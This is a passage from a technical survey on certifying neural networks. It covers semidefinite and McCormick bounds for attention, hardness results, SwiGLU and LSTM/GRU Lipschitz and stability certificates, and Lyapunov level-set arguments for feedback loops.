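In the synthetic instances with linear terms that Ataei tried, the Shor bound was up to 1.40 times the exact maximum on balls and up to 1.23 times on boxes. Larger ratios are possible in both cases, since the row for $t = 1$ has a ratio of 1.5 on an interval, which is both a ball and a box in one dimension.

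At the radii that Ataei used on GPT-2, the linear terms dominate, and the semidefinite score intervals were a median 3.3 times narrower than those from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Most of this improvement must come from the linear terms. Let $L = \rho\|p\| + \rho'\|p'\|$ be the largest possible sum of the two linear terms. Reversing the signs of both perturbations reverses this sum but leaves the bilinear term unchanged, so the true interval is at least $2L$ wide. Bounding the three terms separately gives a width of $2L + 2\rho\rho'\|Q\|$, which is only slightly more than $2L$ at these radii, so no method can improve on it by a factor of 3.3.

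The Cauchy–Schwarz bound in Ataei's accuracy proof is coarser because it replaces $\|M\bar z_j\|$ with $\|M\|\,\|\bar z_j\|$, which can be much larger if the key does not point in the direction that $M$ stretches most. If the experiment used that bound, a closed formula with the exact norms of $p$ and $p'$ would recover most of the improvement without a semidefinite program. So for score intervals alone, the moment matrix helps mainly when the bilinear term is comparable to the linear ones.

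### What no efficient method can do

Ataei considers one attention head and a linear function of its output, such as the head's contribution to the difference between two output logits. The certification problem is to find the largest value of this function over all permitted tokens, which is NP-hard even for two tokens in boxes, one of which is the query. The looseness over boxes is therefore not specific to the Shor relaxation.

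The reduction starts from an integer matrix $Q$. The query contains the entries of $u$, the other token contains the entries of $u'$, and the weights make their score $u^\top Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$. The query's score with itself is 0. The value read from the other token is 1 and the value read from the query is 0, whatever $u$ and $u'$ are. The output is thus the attention weight on the other token,

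$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^\top Qu'/T}},$$

which increases with $u^\top Qu'$. Finding its maximum amounts to finding the infinity-to-one norm of $Q$. By a construction of Alon and Naor, any graph gives rise to a matrix whose norm is four times the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of its nodes. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of a given size is NP-hard, so the certification problem is too.

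Approximation is also hard. Ataei replaces $T$ with a polynomial-time estimate of the norm from the semidefinite relaxation. This estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.785, so the score width lies between 1.12 and 2. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range. Inverting the logistic function would then estimate the norm to within a factor of 1.038. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum cut to within a factor better than 17/16, about 1.063. The supposed algorithm therefore cannot exist unless P = NP.

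Both results concern the worst instance of a family built from graphs, so they do not imply that trained heads are hard. They do show that, over boxes, no choice of planes, multipliers or lifted variables can be both efficient and uniformly accurate once scores vary by about one unit. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient method can estimate even the largest single score within a guaranteed factor below $K_G$, so the Shor relaxation is the best possible in this sense.

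The softmax is easy to bound exactly when each score ranges over a fixed interval and the values are constant. In the worst case, the keys with the highest values have scores at the upper ends of their intervals, and all other keys have scores at the lower ends. Sorting the $n$ keys by value leaves only $n + 1$ cases to check.

| Query | Permitted tokens | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | boxes, zonotopes or ellipsoids | polynomial time |
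| any | a finite list for each position | polynomial time |
| varying | two tokens in centred balls, constant values | polynomial time |
| varying | two tokens in boxes | NP-hard |
| varying | two tokens in boxes, score width from 1.12 to 2 | no efficient bound within 1/200 of the output range, unless P = NP |
| varying | balls, with more keys or varying values | unsettled |

The hardness proofs encode a cut in the corners of a box, so they do not carry over to balls, which have no corners. Nobody seems to have established whether the problem over balls becomes hard with more keys or with values that vary.

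### Fixing the query

If the query is fixed, each score and each value depends on only one token. Write $s_j$ for the score of key $j$ and $h_j$ for its value along the chosen output direction. The head's output is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and it reaches at least $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

Each term can be maximized separately because no token appears in two of them. The sum of the maxima decreases as $\lambda$ grows, and the exact worst case is the $\lambda$ at which the sum reaches zero.

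For example, suppose one key has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score $v$ and value $1 - v$ for some $v$ in $[-1, 1]$. The output is at least $\lambda$ exactly when $e^v(1 - v - \lambda) - \lambda \ge 0$. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the left side is largest at $v = -\lambda$, where it equals $e^{-\lambda} - \lambda$. This is zero at $\lambda \approx 0.567$, so the maximum output is about 0.567, attained at $v \approx -0.567$.

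The same calculation works when each position has a list of candidates. If each of ten positions, including the query's, allows 20 synonyms, there are about $10^{13}$ inputs, but it is enough to solve 20 fixed-query problems, one for each candidate at the query position. Ataei also solved the fixed-query problem for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and other certificates can be tested against these exact values.

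In a deep network, assuming a fixed query is realistic mainly in the first layer. Even if an attacker cannot change the token at the query position, that token's representation after the first attention layer depends on every token it has attended to.

### Coupling scores with values

In the example with two keys, the score of the second key ranges over $[-1, 1]$ and its value over $[0, 2]$. A bound that treats these ranges separately multiplies the highest attention weight, 0.731, by the highest value, 2, giving 1.46. The true worst case is 0.567 because the value falls as the score rises.

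A bound that depends only on the ranges of the score and the value cannot go below 1.46. If the score and the value came from two independent entries of the token, their ranges would be the same, but some input would produce 1.46, and the bound must hold in that case too. Ataei uses this argument on a similar pair of keys to show that an accurate certificate has to couple scores with values.

The full-head relaxation does this by putting the attention weights $a_j$ into the moment matrix alongside the perturbations $u_j$ of all the tokens. The output then contains the lifted products of $a_j$ and $u_j$:

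$$\sum_j\left(\bar a_j h_j^0 + g_j^\top Y[a_j,u_j]\right),$$

where $h_j^0$ is the nominal value of key $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of its value. The lifted scores use the same perturbations, through their means and the block $Y[u_i, u_j]$ for the query and the key. Raising a score by moving a token therefore also changes the value read from that token. An exponential-cone constraint keeps each weight above the exponential that the softmax prescribes, and a straight line through the endpoints of the exponential's range bounds it from above.

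RLT constraints strengthen the coupling. Multiplying $a_j \ge 0$ by the ball constraint gives $\|Y[a_j, u_j]\| \le \rho_j\bar a_j$, so a key with little attention contributes little through its perturbation. The product $(a_j - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j) \ge 0$, where $a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}$ are certified bounds on the weight, limits the weight's variance under the distribution behind $X$. In the example, the weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so its standard deviation is at most half the difference, 0.231. The perturbation $v$ has a standard deviation of at most 1. Positive semidefiniteness then keeps the lifted product within 0.231 of the product of the two means.

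On Ataei's two-key instance, where the score also rises as the value falls, the relaxation returned the exact worst case to within solver precision. The certificate covers one head at a time, for perturbations of its normalized input tokens.

### Is there a LipSDP for attention?

LipSDP also collects all its operations in one semidefinite program, but no published certificate of this type appears to include attention scores. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes the program sparser but still builds it from incremental quadratic constraints on activation functions alone. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) treats attention, but describes its bilinear transformations as "non-trivial to encode as convex optimization problems" and uses bound propagation for them instead.

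Work on Lipschitz networks has mostly removed the query-key product instead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, describes distance-based scores from Kim and colleagues, with a Lipschitz bound that worsens as sequences get longer, and LipsFormer, which uses a scaled cosine similarity. According to the review, no transformer is known to have reached certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

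A global LipSDP bound is impossible for dot-product attention, but a local one is not. For two inputs in the same pair of balls, the midpoint argument that bounded the change in a product $xy$ also bounds the change $r$ in the bilinear term:

$$r^2 \le \|Q\|^2(\rho^2 + \rho'^2)\left(\|\Delta u\|^2 + \|\Delta u'\|^2\right).$$

This constraint has no constant term and could enter the LipSDP matrix with its own multiplier. The products of attention weights and values would need a constraint of the same kind. The resulting Lipschitz constant would hold only while the query and key stay in their balls, so certifying a whole network would also require proving that they do.

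## How are SwiGLU and other gates bounded?

In a transformer's feed-forward layer, the product to bound is $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$. One factor passes through a nonlinear function before the multiplication, so a certificate needs a constraint on SiLU as well as one on the product. The slope of SiLU is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(a) = \sigma(a)\,[1 + a(1 - \sigma(a))].$$

Differentiating again gives $\sigma'(a)\,[2 - a\tanh(a/2)]$, which is zero at $a \approx \pm2.399$. The slope reaches its maximum of about 1.0998 at the positive root. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-a) = a$, the slopes at $a$ and $-a$ add up to 1, so the minimum is about −0.0998, at the negative root. The slope is negative for all $a$ below about −1.278, where SiLU reaches its lowest value of −0.278.

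With $s = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ and the constants rounded outwards, the global slope bound is

$$(\Delta s + 0.1\,\Delta a)(1.1\,\Delta a - \Delta s) \ge 0.$$

SiLU's sector bound is narrower than its slope bound. The ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)/a$ equals $\sigma(a)$, so SiLU has the same sector as ReLU, from 0 to 1. A verifier can reuse ReLU's sector bound for SiLU, but reusing ReLU's slope bound would make the certificate invalid.

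### Composing two constraints

The simplest method bounds $s = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ first and then treats $s\cdot b$ as an ordinary product. Let $a$ lie in $[1, 3]$ and $b$ in $[-2, 2]$. SiLU increases on this interval, so $s$ runs from 0.731 to 2.858. Its slope stays between 0.927 and 1.1, which gives a tighter slope constraint than the global one. SiLU is also almost straight here, lying below the chord $0.731 + 1.063(a - 1)$ by at most 0.039.

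The half-widths of $s$ and $b$ are 1.063 and 2, so the largest McCormick gap is about 2.13, compared with 2 for the bare product $ab$ on the same box. The gap is larger because SiLU maps an interval of length 2 to one of length 2.127. Replacing $s$ by its bounding lines in $a$ adds at most 0.08 to the gap.

For a Lipschitz proof, the midpoint identity becomes $\Delta w = \bar b\,\Delta s + \bar s\,\Delta b$. Inserting the bounds on $s$, $b$ and the slope gives

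$$|\Delta w| \le 2.2\,|\Delta a| + 2.858\,|\Delta b|,$$

and hence a Lipschitz constant of 3.61 on this box.

### One plane for both inputs

Composition becomes looser when SiLU bends. Let $a$ range over $[-3, 3]$ instead, so that $s$ runs from −0.278 to 2.858. A joint bound looks for a plane $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$ that lies below the surface $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$ itself. For a fixed $a$, the surface is a straight line in $b$, so a plane that lies below it at $b = -2$ and $b = 2$ lies below it everywhere in between. That leaves two one-variable conditions:

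$$\alpha a + \gamma + 2\beta \le 2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a), \qquad \alpha a + \gamma - 2\beta \le -2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a).$$

For any chosen $\alpha$, minimizing two functions of $a$ gives the best $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The table compares the results with composed planes of the same slope in $a$.

| Slope in $a$ | Composed plane | Mean gap | Joint plane | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $-a - 0.278b - 3.272$ | 3.272 | $-a - 0.142b - 3$ | 3.000 |
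| 0 | $1.290b - 3.136$ | 3.136 | $1.290b - 3.136$ | 3.136 |
| 1 | $a + 2.858b - 5.715$ | 5.715 | $a + 2.179b - 4.358$ | 4.358 |

The composed bound in the last row is looser because composition does not use the fact that $s$ is a function of $a$. Its plane combines the McCormick plane $2s + 2.858b - 5.715$ with the line $s \ge a/2$. On the edge $b = -2$, the McCormick plane touches the product only at $a = 3$, where $s$ is largest, while the line touches SiLU only at $a = 0$. The composed plane includes the error from both, so it never touches the product on this edge. At $(3, -2)$ it gives −8.43, while the joint plane gives the true value, −5.715. A better choice of line and interpolated plane reduces the composed mean gap for this slope to about 4.70, still above 4.358.

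The choice between composition and a joint plane matters less if the rest of the network does not fix the slope. The smallest mean gap is then 3.136 with composition and 3 with a joint plane. On $[1, 3]$, it is 2.127 with both methods because SiLU is so close to its chord there.

### From the Jacobian to a Lipschitz constant

A third approach bounds the derivatives directly. On a convex set, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is the largest length of its gradient, a fact that Luo and colleagues use to check their constants for activation functions. For one gated unit the gradient is

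$$\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)\,b,\;\; \mathrm{SiLU}(a)\big).$$

On the box with $a$ in $[1, 3]$ and $b$ in $[-2, 2]$, the gradient of $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$ has a maximum length of 3.592, at $a = 3$, $b = \pm2$. The composed bound of 3.61 is slightly higher because it combines SiLU's steepest slope, at $a = 2.4$, with its largest value, at $a = 3$.

On a ball of radius $R$ around the origin, $|\mathrm{SiLU}(a)| \le |a|$ and the slope bound give

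$$\sqrt{1.1^2b^2 + a^2} \le 1.1R.$$

The bound grows linearly with $R$ because the largest gradient on the ball does, not because the estimate is loose. For $R = 10$ the bound is 11, and the gradient at $a = 2.4$ on the edge of the ball has length 10.9.

In a full SwiGLU layer, the gate and value signals are $W_gz$ and $W_vz$ for the same input $z$, and a third matrix $W_o$ maps the products to the output. By the product rule, the Jacobian is

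$$W_o\big[\operatorname{Diag}(\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_gz)\odot W_vz)\,W_g + \operatorname{Diag}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_gz))\,W_v\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, and no entry of $W_vz$ exceeds the length of the longest row of $W_v$ times $\|z\|$. Write $r$ for the longest row of a matrix and $s$ for its largest singular value (its spectral norm), with subscripts for the gate, value and output matrices. The norm of the Jacobian is then at most

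$$s_o\,(1.1\,r_vs_g + r_gs_v)\,\|z\|.$$

The bound uses the row norm because a gate acts on each hidden unit separately. Using only spectral norms would also give a valid bound, but a looser one, since no row's norm exceeds the spectral norm of its matrix.

### A certificate for normalized inputs

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* turns this local bound into a global one by placing a normalization layer before the gate. Let $\rho$ be the root mean square (RMS) of the $d$ entries of the input $x$. The RMSNorm layer in the paper computes $z = \tau x/\sqrt{\tau^2 + \rho^2}$ with a fixed gain $\tau$, so $\|z\|$ never exceeds $\sqrt d\,\tau$. The layer's own Jacobian has norm $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2 + \rho^2}$, which shrinks as $\|z\|$ grows. Their product is

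$$\sqrt d\,\frac{\tau^2\rho}{\tau^2 + \rho^2} \le \frac{\sqrt d\,\tau}{2},$$

half of what separate bounds on the two factors would give. The Lipschitz constant of the normalized block is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt d\,\tau\,s_o\,(1.1\,r_vs_g + r_gs_v).$$

According to the paper's AI-use statement, generative AI helped extend the argument to SwiGLU. The proof is correct and short enough to check by hand.

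The two products in each Jacobian term can also swap roles, and the paper lists four valid versions of the bracket. Two of them are $2.1\,r_gs_v$ and $2.1\,r_vs_g$. The smaller of these two is never larger than the theorem's bracket, so a certificate for given weights should use it. If $r_vs_g = 5$ and $r_gs_v = 1$, the bracket falls from 6.5 to 2.1.

If the row norms of both matrices are at most $r$ and their spectral norms are at most $s$, the certificate depends on these limits only through their product $rs$. To choose $r$ and $s$ for a given product, the paper considers an $m \times d$ matrix whose singular values all equal $s$ and whose rows all have length $r$. Its squared entries add up to both $ds^2$ and $mr^2$, so $r/s = \sqrt{d/m}$. For a hidden layer four times as wide as the input, this ratio is 1/2, which allows a spectral norm 41% larger than limiting the spectral norm alone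 would allow at the same certified constant.

The paper tested the split on ten-class problems with 64 inputs and 256 hidden units, where another SwiGLU block supplied the labels. At 70% accuracy, training with both limits gave a median certified radius 1.2 times the radius from training with only a spectral limit. The split gave no benefit when the labelling block used only eight of its hidden units.

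The certificate assumes that the normalization layer never increases distances. For RMSNorm, this requires the stabilizer, the constant added under the square root, to be at least the square of the gain. The certificate also assumes one gain for all coordinates and no biases in the gate and value matrices. Standard RMSNorm layers have a separate gain for each coordinate, and their stabilizers are often tiny. For such layers, *Hista and Numca* proves a Lipschitz bound equal to the largest gain divided by the square root of the stabilizer. With a gain of 1 and a stabilizer of $10^{-6}$, this bound is 1,000, and the factor $\sqrt d\,\tau/2$ in the certificate becomes $500\sqrt d$. Only inputs close to zero cause a factor this large. On a ball in which every input has an RMS of at least 1, the factor is at most $\sqrt d$.

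The constant is for the block without its residual connection. Adding the input back can raise it from $L$ to $1 + L$, so the paper replaces the sum with a weighted average to keep a stack of blocks from expanding distances.

Sigmoid gates need fewer limits on the weights. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so changing the input by $\Delta z$ changes each gate by at most $\frac14r\|\Delta z\|$, where $r$ is the norm of the longest row of the gate's weight matrix. If the gated signal has Lipschitz constant $L_U$ and norm at most $M$, the gated output has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_U + Mr/4$. This bound does not require a limit on the gate matrix's spectral norm. The original GLU had no bound like $M$ on the signal that its gate multiplies.

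### Verifying LSTM gates

Verification of gated networks began with recurrent models, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. An LSTM updates its cell state $c$ and hidden state $h$ by

$$c^+ = \sigma(f)\odot c + \sigma(i)\odot\tanh(g), \qquad h^+ = \sigma(o)\odot\tanh(c^+),$$

where $f$, $i$, $g$ and $o$ are affine functions of the current input and the previous hidden state. Each step thus contains three products, and errors in their bounds carry over to all later steps.

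In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) gave what they describe as the first guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs. Their verifier uses bound propagation, with a backward pass from the output to the input sequence. The final bound has a separate term for the input at each step, so it can also cover an attack on a single word.

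POPQORN finds the planes that enclose each product by gradient-based optimization. According to Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, this is too slow for practical uses such as speech recognition and has no guarantee of converging to the best plane. Their own verifier, Prover, bounds $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ jointly in three steps:

1. Back-substitution gives an interval for each of the two inputs.
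2. A linear program finds the plane with the smallest total gap over a sample of points in the box, on condition that it lies below the surface at each of them.
3. The verifier finds the largest violation between the sampled points and lowers the plane by that amount.

The SwiGLU box with $a$ in $[-3, 3]$ shows why the last step matters. If the sample contains only the four corners, the plane $a + 2.858b - 3$ meets every condition and has the same total gap as the best joint plane. But at $(0, 2)$ the plane gives 2.715 and the true output is 0, so the verifier would have to lower the plane by 2.715. A denser sample rules out this plane and leads to $-a - 0.142b - 3$, which needs no correction. The gap converges to the optimum as the number of samples grows.

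Ryou and colleagues report that the optimal planes for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ have no closed form. SwiGLU is easier to bound because it is linear in $b$, so the search for violations only has to cover two edges. The same is true of the LSTM's forget gate, where a sigmoid multiplies the cell state.

Prover also computes several valid planes for each product and uses gradient descent to choose the combination that works best for the final proof, as with the adjustable McCormick planes for attention. Ryou and colleagues applied the verifier to speech classifiers, including the squaring and logarithm steps that turn raw audio into network inputs. The lower plane printed in the paper's worked example is positive at some points where the product is zero, so the example is not a reliable test for an implementation.

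### Do gates break the Lur'e–Postnikov test?

An engineer who puts a recurrent network in a control loop needs to know that the loop will settle however long it runs, so a bound for a fixed number of steps is not enough. The usual proof constructs a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative quantity that decreases at every step until the system reaches equilibrium.

Lur'e–Postnikov theory deals with a linear system in feedback with scalar nonlinearities $\varphi_i$, each having a sector and a slope bound. Its Lyapunov function contains terms of the form

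$$x^\top Px + 2\sum_iQ_i\int_0^{q_i}\varphi_i(t)\,dt,$$

where $x$ is the state, $q_i$ is the input to $\varphi_i$, and the solver chooses the matrix $P$ and the weights $Q_i \ge 0$. The integrals carry information about the shape of each nonlinearity, so the test can succeed where a quadratic function alone fails.

Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, argue that GRU and LSTM gates do not fit this test. The integral from 0 to $q_i$ is a single number when there is one input, but its value can depend on the path when there are several. For example, if two units gate each other, with outputs $\sigma(x_2)x_1$ and $\sigma(x_1)x_2$, integrating from the origin to $(2, 1)$ gives 1.44 when moving along $x_1$ first and 1.71 when moving along $x_2$ first. The integral therefore does not define a function of the state, and the Lyapunov function is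 not available.

As worded, their proposition is too broad. It concerns a product of two functions "applied componentwise", but each output then depends on only one coordinate, so the integral is well defined. They note this exception in a remark. The argument does apply to actual GRUs, because their weight matrices make each gate depend on the whole state.

The proposed replacement, the LP-GRNN, updates its state by

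$$h_k = (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\odot\tilde h_k + \sigma(\alpha)\odot h_{k-1},$$

with a vector $\alpha$ that training fixes once and for all. The candidate state $\tilde h_k$ still depends on a sigmoid signal, but that signal is added inside a tanh instead of multiplying the state. Every remaining nonlinearity then has a single input, and stability reduces to a semidefinite feasibility problem.

The drawback is that the fraction of its old state a unit keeps no longer depends on the input. A unit with $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.9$ always keeps 90% of its old state at each step and 35% after ten steps. A GRU's gates do depend on the input, so it can hold a value for many steps and then discard it.

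Hilgert and Schwung compared how accurately networks predict a jet engine's remaining life from a window of 30 time steps of simulated data. The average error was 19.41 for the GRU, 20.65 for the LP-GRNN, 21.24 for the LSTM and 23.87 for a network without memory. These are averages over all trials of a hyperparameter search, with standard deviations between 1.06 and 4.23, so they are weak evidence about the best model of each type. The loss of selective memory may also not show up in such short windows. The stability proof covered a linearized boiler with a three-neuron sensor network, and Hilgert and Schwung expect the quadratic growth of the matrix inequality to be a limitation for larger networks. They also note that complex tasks may require a bigger LP-GRNN.

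Stability proofs for ordinary GRUs existed before this work, and they use the gates' bounded range instead of an integral. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, write the update of each state entry as

$$x_j^+ = z_jx_j + (1 - z_j)r_j,$$

where the gate $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate $r_j$ is a tanh. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number in $[-1, 1]$, so a state in $[-1, 1]$ stays there. Trajectories that start outside the invariant set enter it in finite time.

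With inputs also confined to $[-1, 1]$, every gate has a maximum strictly below 1. Let $\bar z$ be the maximum for $z_j$ and $\bar f$ the maximum for the gate that multiplies the state inside the candidate. If $U$ is the weight matrix of that gated state, then $|r_j| \le \kappa\|x\|_\infty + c$, where $\kappa = \|U\|_\infty\bar f$ and $c$ collects the contributions of the inputs and biases. For $\kappa < 1$ it follows that

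$$\|x^+\|_\infty \le [\bar z + (1 - \bar z)\kappa]\,\|x\|_\infty + c.$$

The bracket is below 1, so the influence of the initial state decays and the remaining state is bounded in terms of $c$, a property called input-to-state stability. With $\bar z = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the bracket is 0.95.

The bounded inputs are essential. If we assume only that $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Such a gate keeps the old state almost unchanged, so no fixed rate of decay exists.

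A stronger property, incremental stability, requires two trajectories with the same inputs to converge. Differences between trajectories obey

$$\Delta x_j^+ = z_j^m\,\Delta x_j + (1 - z_j^m)\,\Delta r_j + (x_j^m - r_j^m)\,\Delta z_j,$$

where the superscript $m$ marks the midpoint of the two runs. The last term is the familiar obstacle to a slope bound on a product. On the invariant set its factor $x_j^m - r_j^m$ is at most 2 in magnitude, so the sigmoid's slope of 1/4 limits the whole term to half the gate's weight norm times the difference in states.

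LSTMs have conditions of the same type. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) derived one for input-to-state stability in *LSTM Neural Networks*. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) gives conditions under which an LSTM can serve as the model in a predictive controller. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM condition by computing a tighter invariant set. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) extends the approach to a single-gate cell.

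Gates therefore rule out one Lyapunov function, but not all stability certificates. Hilgert and Schwung rejected the earlier conditions for GRUs and LSTMs as conservative because those conditions rely on worst-case norms of the weights. That criticism is fair, but their paper compares only prediction accuracy. It does not test how many trained GRUs satisfy the older conditions, or how much accuracy a GRU loses when training enforces them.

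## Where does the bounding set come from, and how is it shown to hold?

Stability proofs for GRUs need little extra work to establish a bounding set, because averaging keeps each state entry in $[-1, 1]$. Query-key products and SwiGLU units have no such averaging, so their bounding set must be proved separately. Suppose a proof uses $w^2 \le x^2$ for the product $w = xy$, which is valid for $|y| \le 1$. If $y$ reaches 3, then $w = 3x$, the inequality fails for any nonzero $x$, and conclusions drawn from it may be false. Recording the largest signals on sample data does not rule this out.

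### A single forward pass

In a single pass, the signals in each layer depend only on earlier layers, so a verifier can compute the sets in order, starting from the allowed inputs. Suppose each entry $w_j$ of a layer's output lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. A weighted sum $y^\top w + b$ then lies in the interval

$$y^\top c + b \;\pm\; \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j,$$

and some corner of the box attains each end. An increasing activation function maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the next one. SiLU needs slightly more care: if the interval contains the point where SiLU is lowest, the lower end is that lowest value, −0.278. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this calculation to find local sector bounds for every neuron of a controller.

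For attention, suppose a token has two entries, with $x_1$ within 0.1 of 1 and $x_2$ within 0.1 of 0. If the query is $2x_1 - x_2$ and the key is $x_1 + x_2$, the query lies in $[1.7, 2.3]$ and the key in $[0.8, 1.2]$. These intervals form the box that the McCormick planes and the local sector constraints require. If the token instead varies in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 around $(1, 0)$, the half-width falls from 0.3 to 0.224 for the query and from 0.2 to 0.141 for the key, because it is now 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the weight row instead of 0.1 times the sum of the row's absolute entries.

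A normalization layer supplies a set of a different kind. Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ entries, divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \kappa}$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\kappa > 0$ is a stabilizer, and then applies a gain $g_i$ and a bias $\beta_i$ to each entry. Before the gains, the squared length of the vector is $d\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \kappa)$, which is below $d$. If no gain is zero, the output $z$ therefore satisfies

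$$\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \beta_i}{g_i}\right)^2 \le d,$$

an ellipsoid centred at the bias. With 768 entries, unit gains and no bias, it is a ball of radius 27.7.

This ellipsoid contains the layer's output for every input, regardless of the input's size or the layer's depth, so a local constraint that holds on the ellipsoid is valid for the whole input space. But the ellipsoid is very wide compared with a perturbation of 0.1, and it does not depend on the nominal token. The signals also lie in the propagated intervals, so a certificate can impose both bounds. The intervals will usually be more useful for small perturbations, and the ellipsoid once the intervals have grown too wide.

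### Proving that a feedback loop stays in the set

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which is the network's next input. The order of computation therefore no longer justifies the sets as it did in a single pass. One can unroll the loop for ten steps and treat it as a deep network, but this does not show that the sets hold after the tenth step.

The standard remedy in control engineering is to find a Lyapunov function $V$ and show that one of its level sets traps the state. Write the system as $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, where $w$ lists all the products $x_ix_j$ and $A$ makes small states decay. Write each local constraint, valid for $x^\top Ex \le \alpha^2$, as a quadratic form in $(x, w)$ with matrix $M_i$. For $V(x) = x^\top Px$, Liao and colleagues use the following conditions, which they take from Kalur and colleagues:

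$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB\\ B^\top P & 0\end{bmatrix} + \sum_i \xi_iM_i \prec \begin{bmatrix} -\eta I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}E \preceq P \preceq \frac{1}{r^2}I, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0,$$

with a small $\eta > 0$. Multiplying the first condition by $(x, w)$ from both sides gives

$$\dot V + \sum_i \xi_i \begin{bmatrix} x\\ w\end{bmatrix}^\top M_i\begin{bmatrix} x\\ w\end{bmatrix} \le -\eta\|x\|^2.$$

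While the state is in the ellipsoid, the sum is nonnegative, so $\dot V \le -\eta\|x\|^2$ and $V$ decreases.

So far, the conclusion assumes that the state is in the ellipsoid. The condition $E/\alpha^2 \preceq P$ lets us remove this assumption. It implies that $x^\top Ex \le \alpha^2V(x)$, so every state with $V \le 1$ lies in the ellipsoid. A trajectory that starts with $V \le 1$ could leave this region only by crossing the surface $V = 1$ from the inside, but $V$ is strictly decreasing on that surface because it lies in the ellipsoid. The trajectory therefore stays in the region, the constraints hold at all times, and the state converges to zero.

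The remaining condition, $P \preceq I/r^2$, places a ball of radius $r$ inside the level set. The proof shows that this ball lies within the region of attraction, the set of all starting points from which the state returns to equilibrium.

The level set is essential because a trajectory can leave the bounding set while $V$ decreases. Take the linear system $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 4x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$, with the unit disc as the bounding set. The function $V = x_1^2 + 8x_2^2$ decreases everywhere except at the origin, but a trajectory that starts inside the disc at $(0.7, 0.7)$ is outside it half a time unit later, at about $(1.27, 0.42)$. If the system contained a product with a constraint valid only on the disc, the proof would stop applying once the trajectory left. Trajectories that start with $V \le 1$ stay in the disc because $V$ never increases and the disc contains this whole level set.

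In discrete time, induction replaces the crossing argument. If $V(x(k)) \le 1$, the local constraints hold at step $k$ and imply $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k)) \le 1$, so the constraints also hold at step $k+1$.

### The argument on a single state

The system $\dot x = -x + x^2$ is small enough to solve the conditions by hand. It has equilibria at 0 and 1, and every trajectory that starts below 1 converges to 0. On $|x| \le \alpha$, the product $w = x^2$ satisfies $w^2 \le \alpha^2x^2$. With $V = px^2$ and a multiplier $\xi$, the first condition requires

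$$\begin{bmatrix} -2p + \xi\alpha^2 & p\\ p & -\xi\end{bmatrix} \prec 0,$$

after which a sufficiently small $\eta$ always exists. A two-by-two matrix of this form is negative definite exactly when $\xi > 0$ and $\xi(2p - \xi\alpha^2) > p^2$, which rearranges to

$$\alpha^2\xi^2 - 2p\,\xi + p^2 < 0.$$

Some $\xi$ satisfies this only if the discriminant, $4p^2(1 - \alpha^2)$, is positive, so the condition fails for every $\alpha \ge 1$. The choice $\xi = p$ works for every $\alpha < 1$. Setting $p = 1/\alpha^2$ then makes the level set $V \le 1$ equal to the interval $|x| \le \alpha$, and $r = \alpha$.

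As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method certifies every starting point between −1 and 1. The upper limit is exact, since a state that starts at 1 stays there. The method misses every starting point at or below −1 because the level sets of $px^2$ are symmetric about zero.

In larger systems, the best $\alpha$ is not obvious. A smaller set gives tighter constraints but leaves less room for the level set. For fixed $E$ and $\alpha$, the conditions are linear in $P$, the multipliers and $1/r^2$, so a semidefinite program finds the largest $r$. Liao and colleagues solve this program for each $\alpha$ on a grid and keep the best result.

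### How much the valley constraints enlarge the region

Their two-state test system is

$$\dot x_1 = -50x_1 - 16x_2 + 13.8\,x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 13x_1 - 9x_2 + 5.5\,x_1x_2.$$

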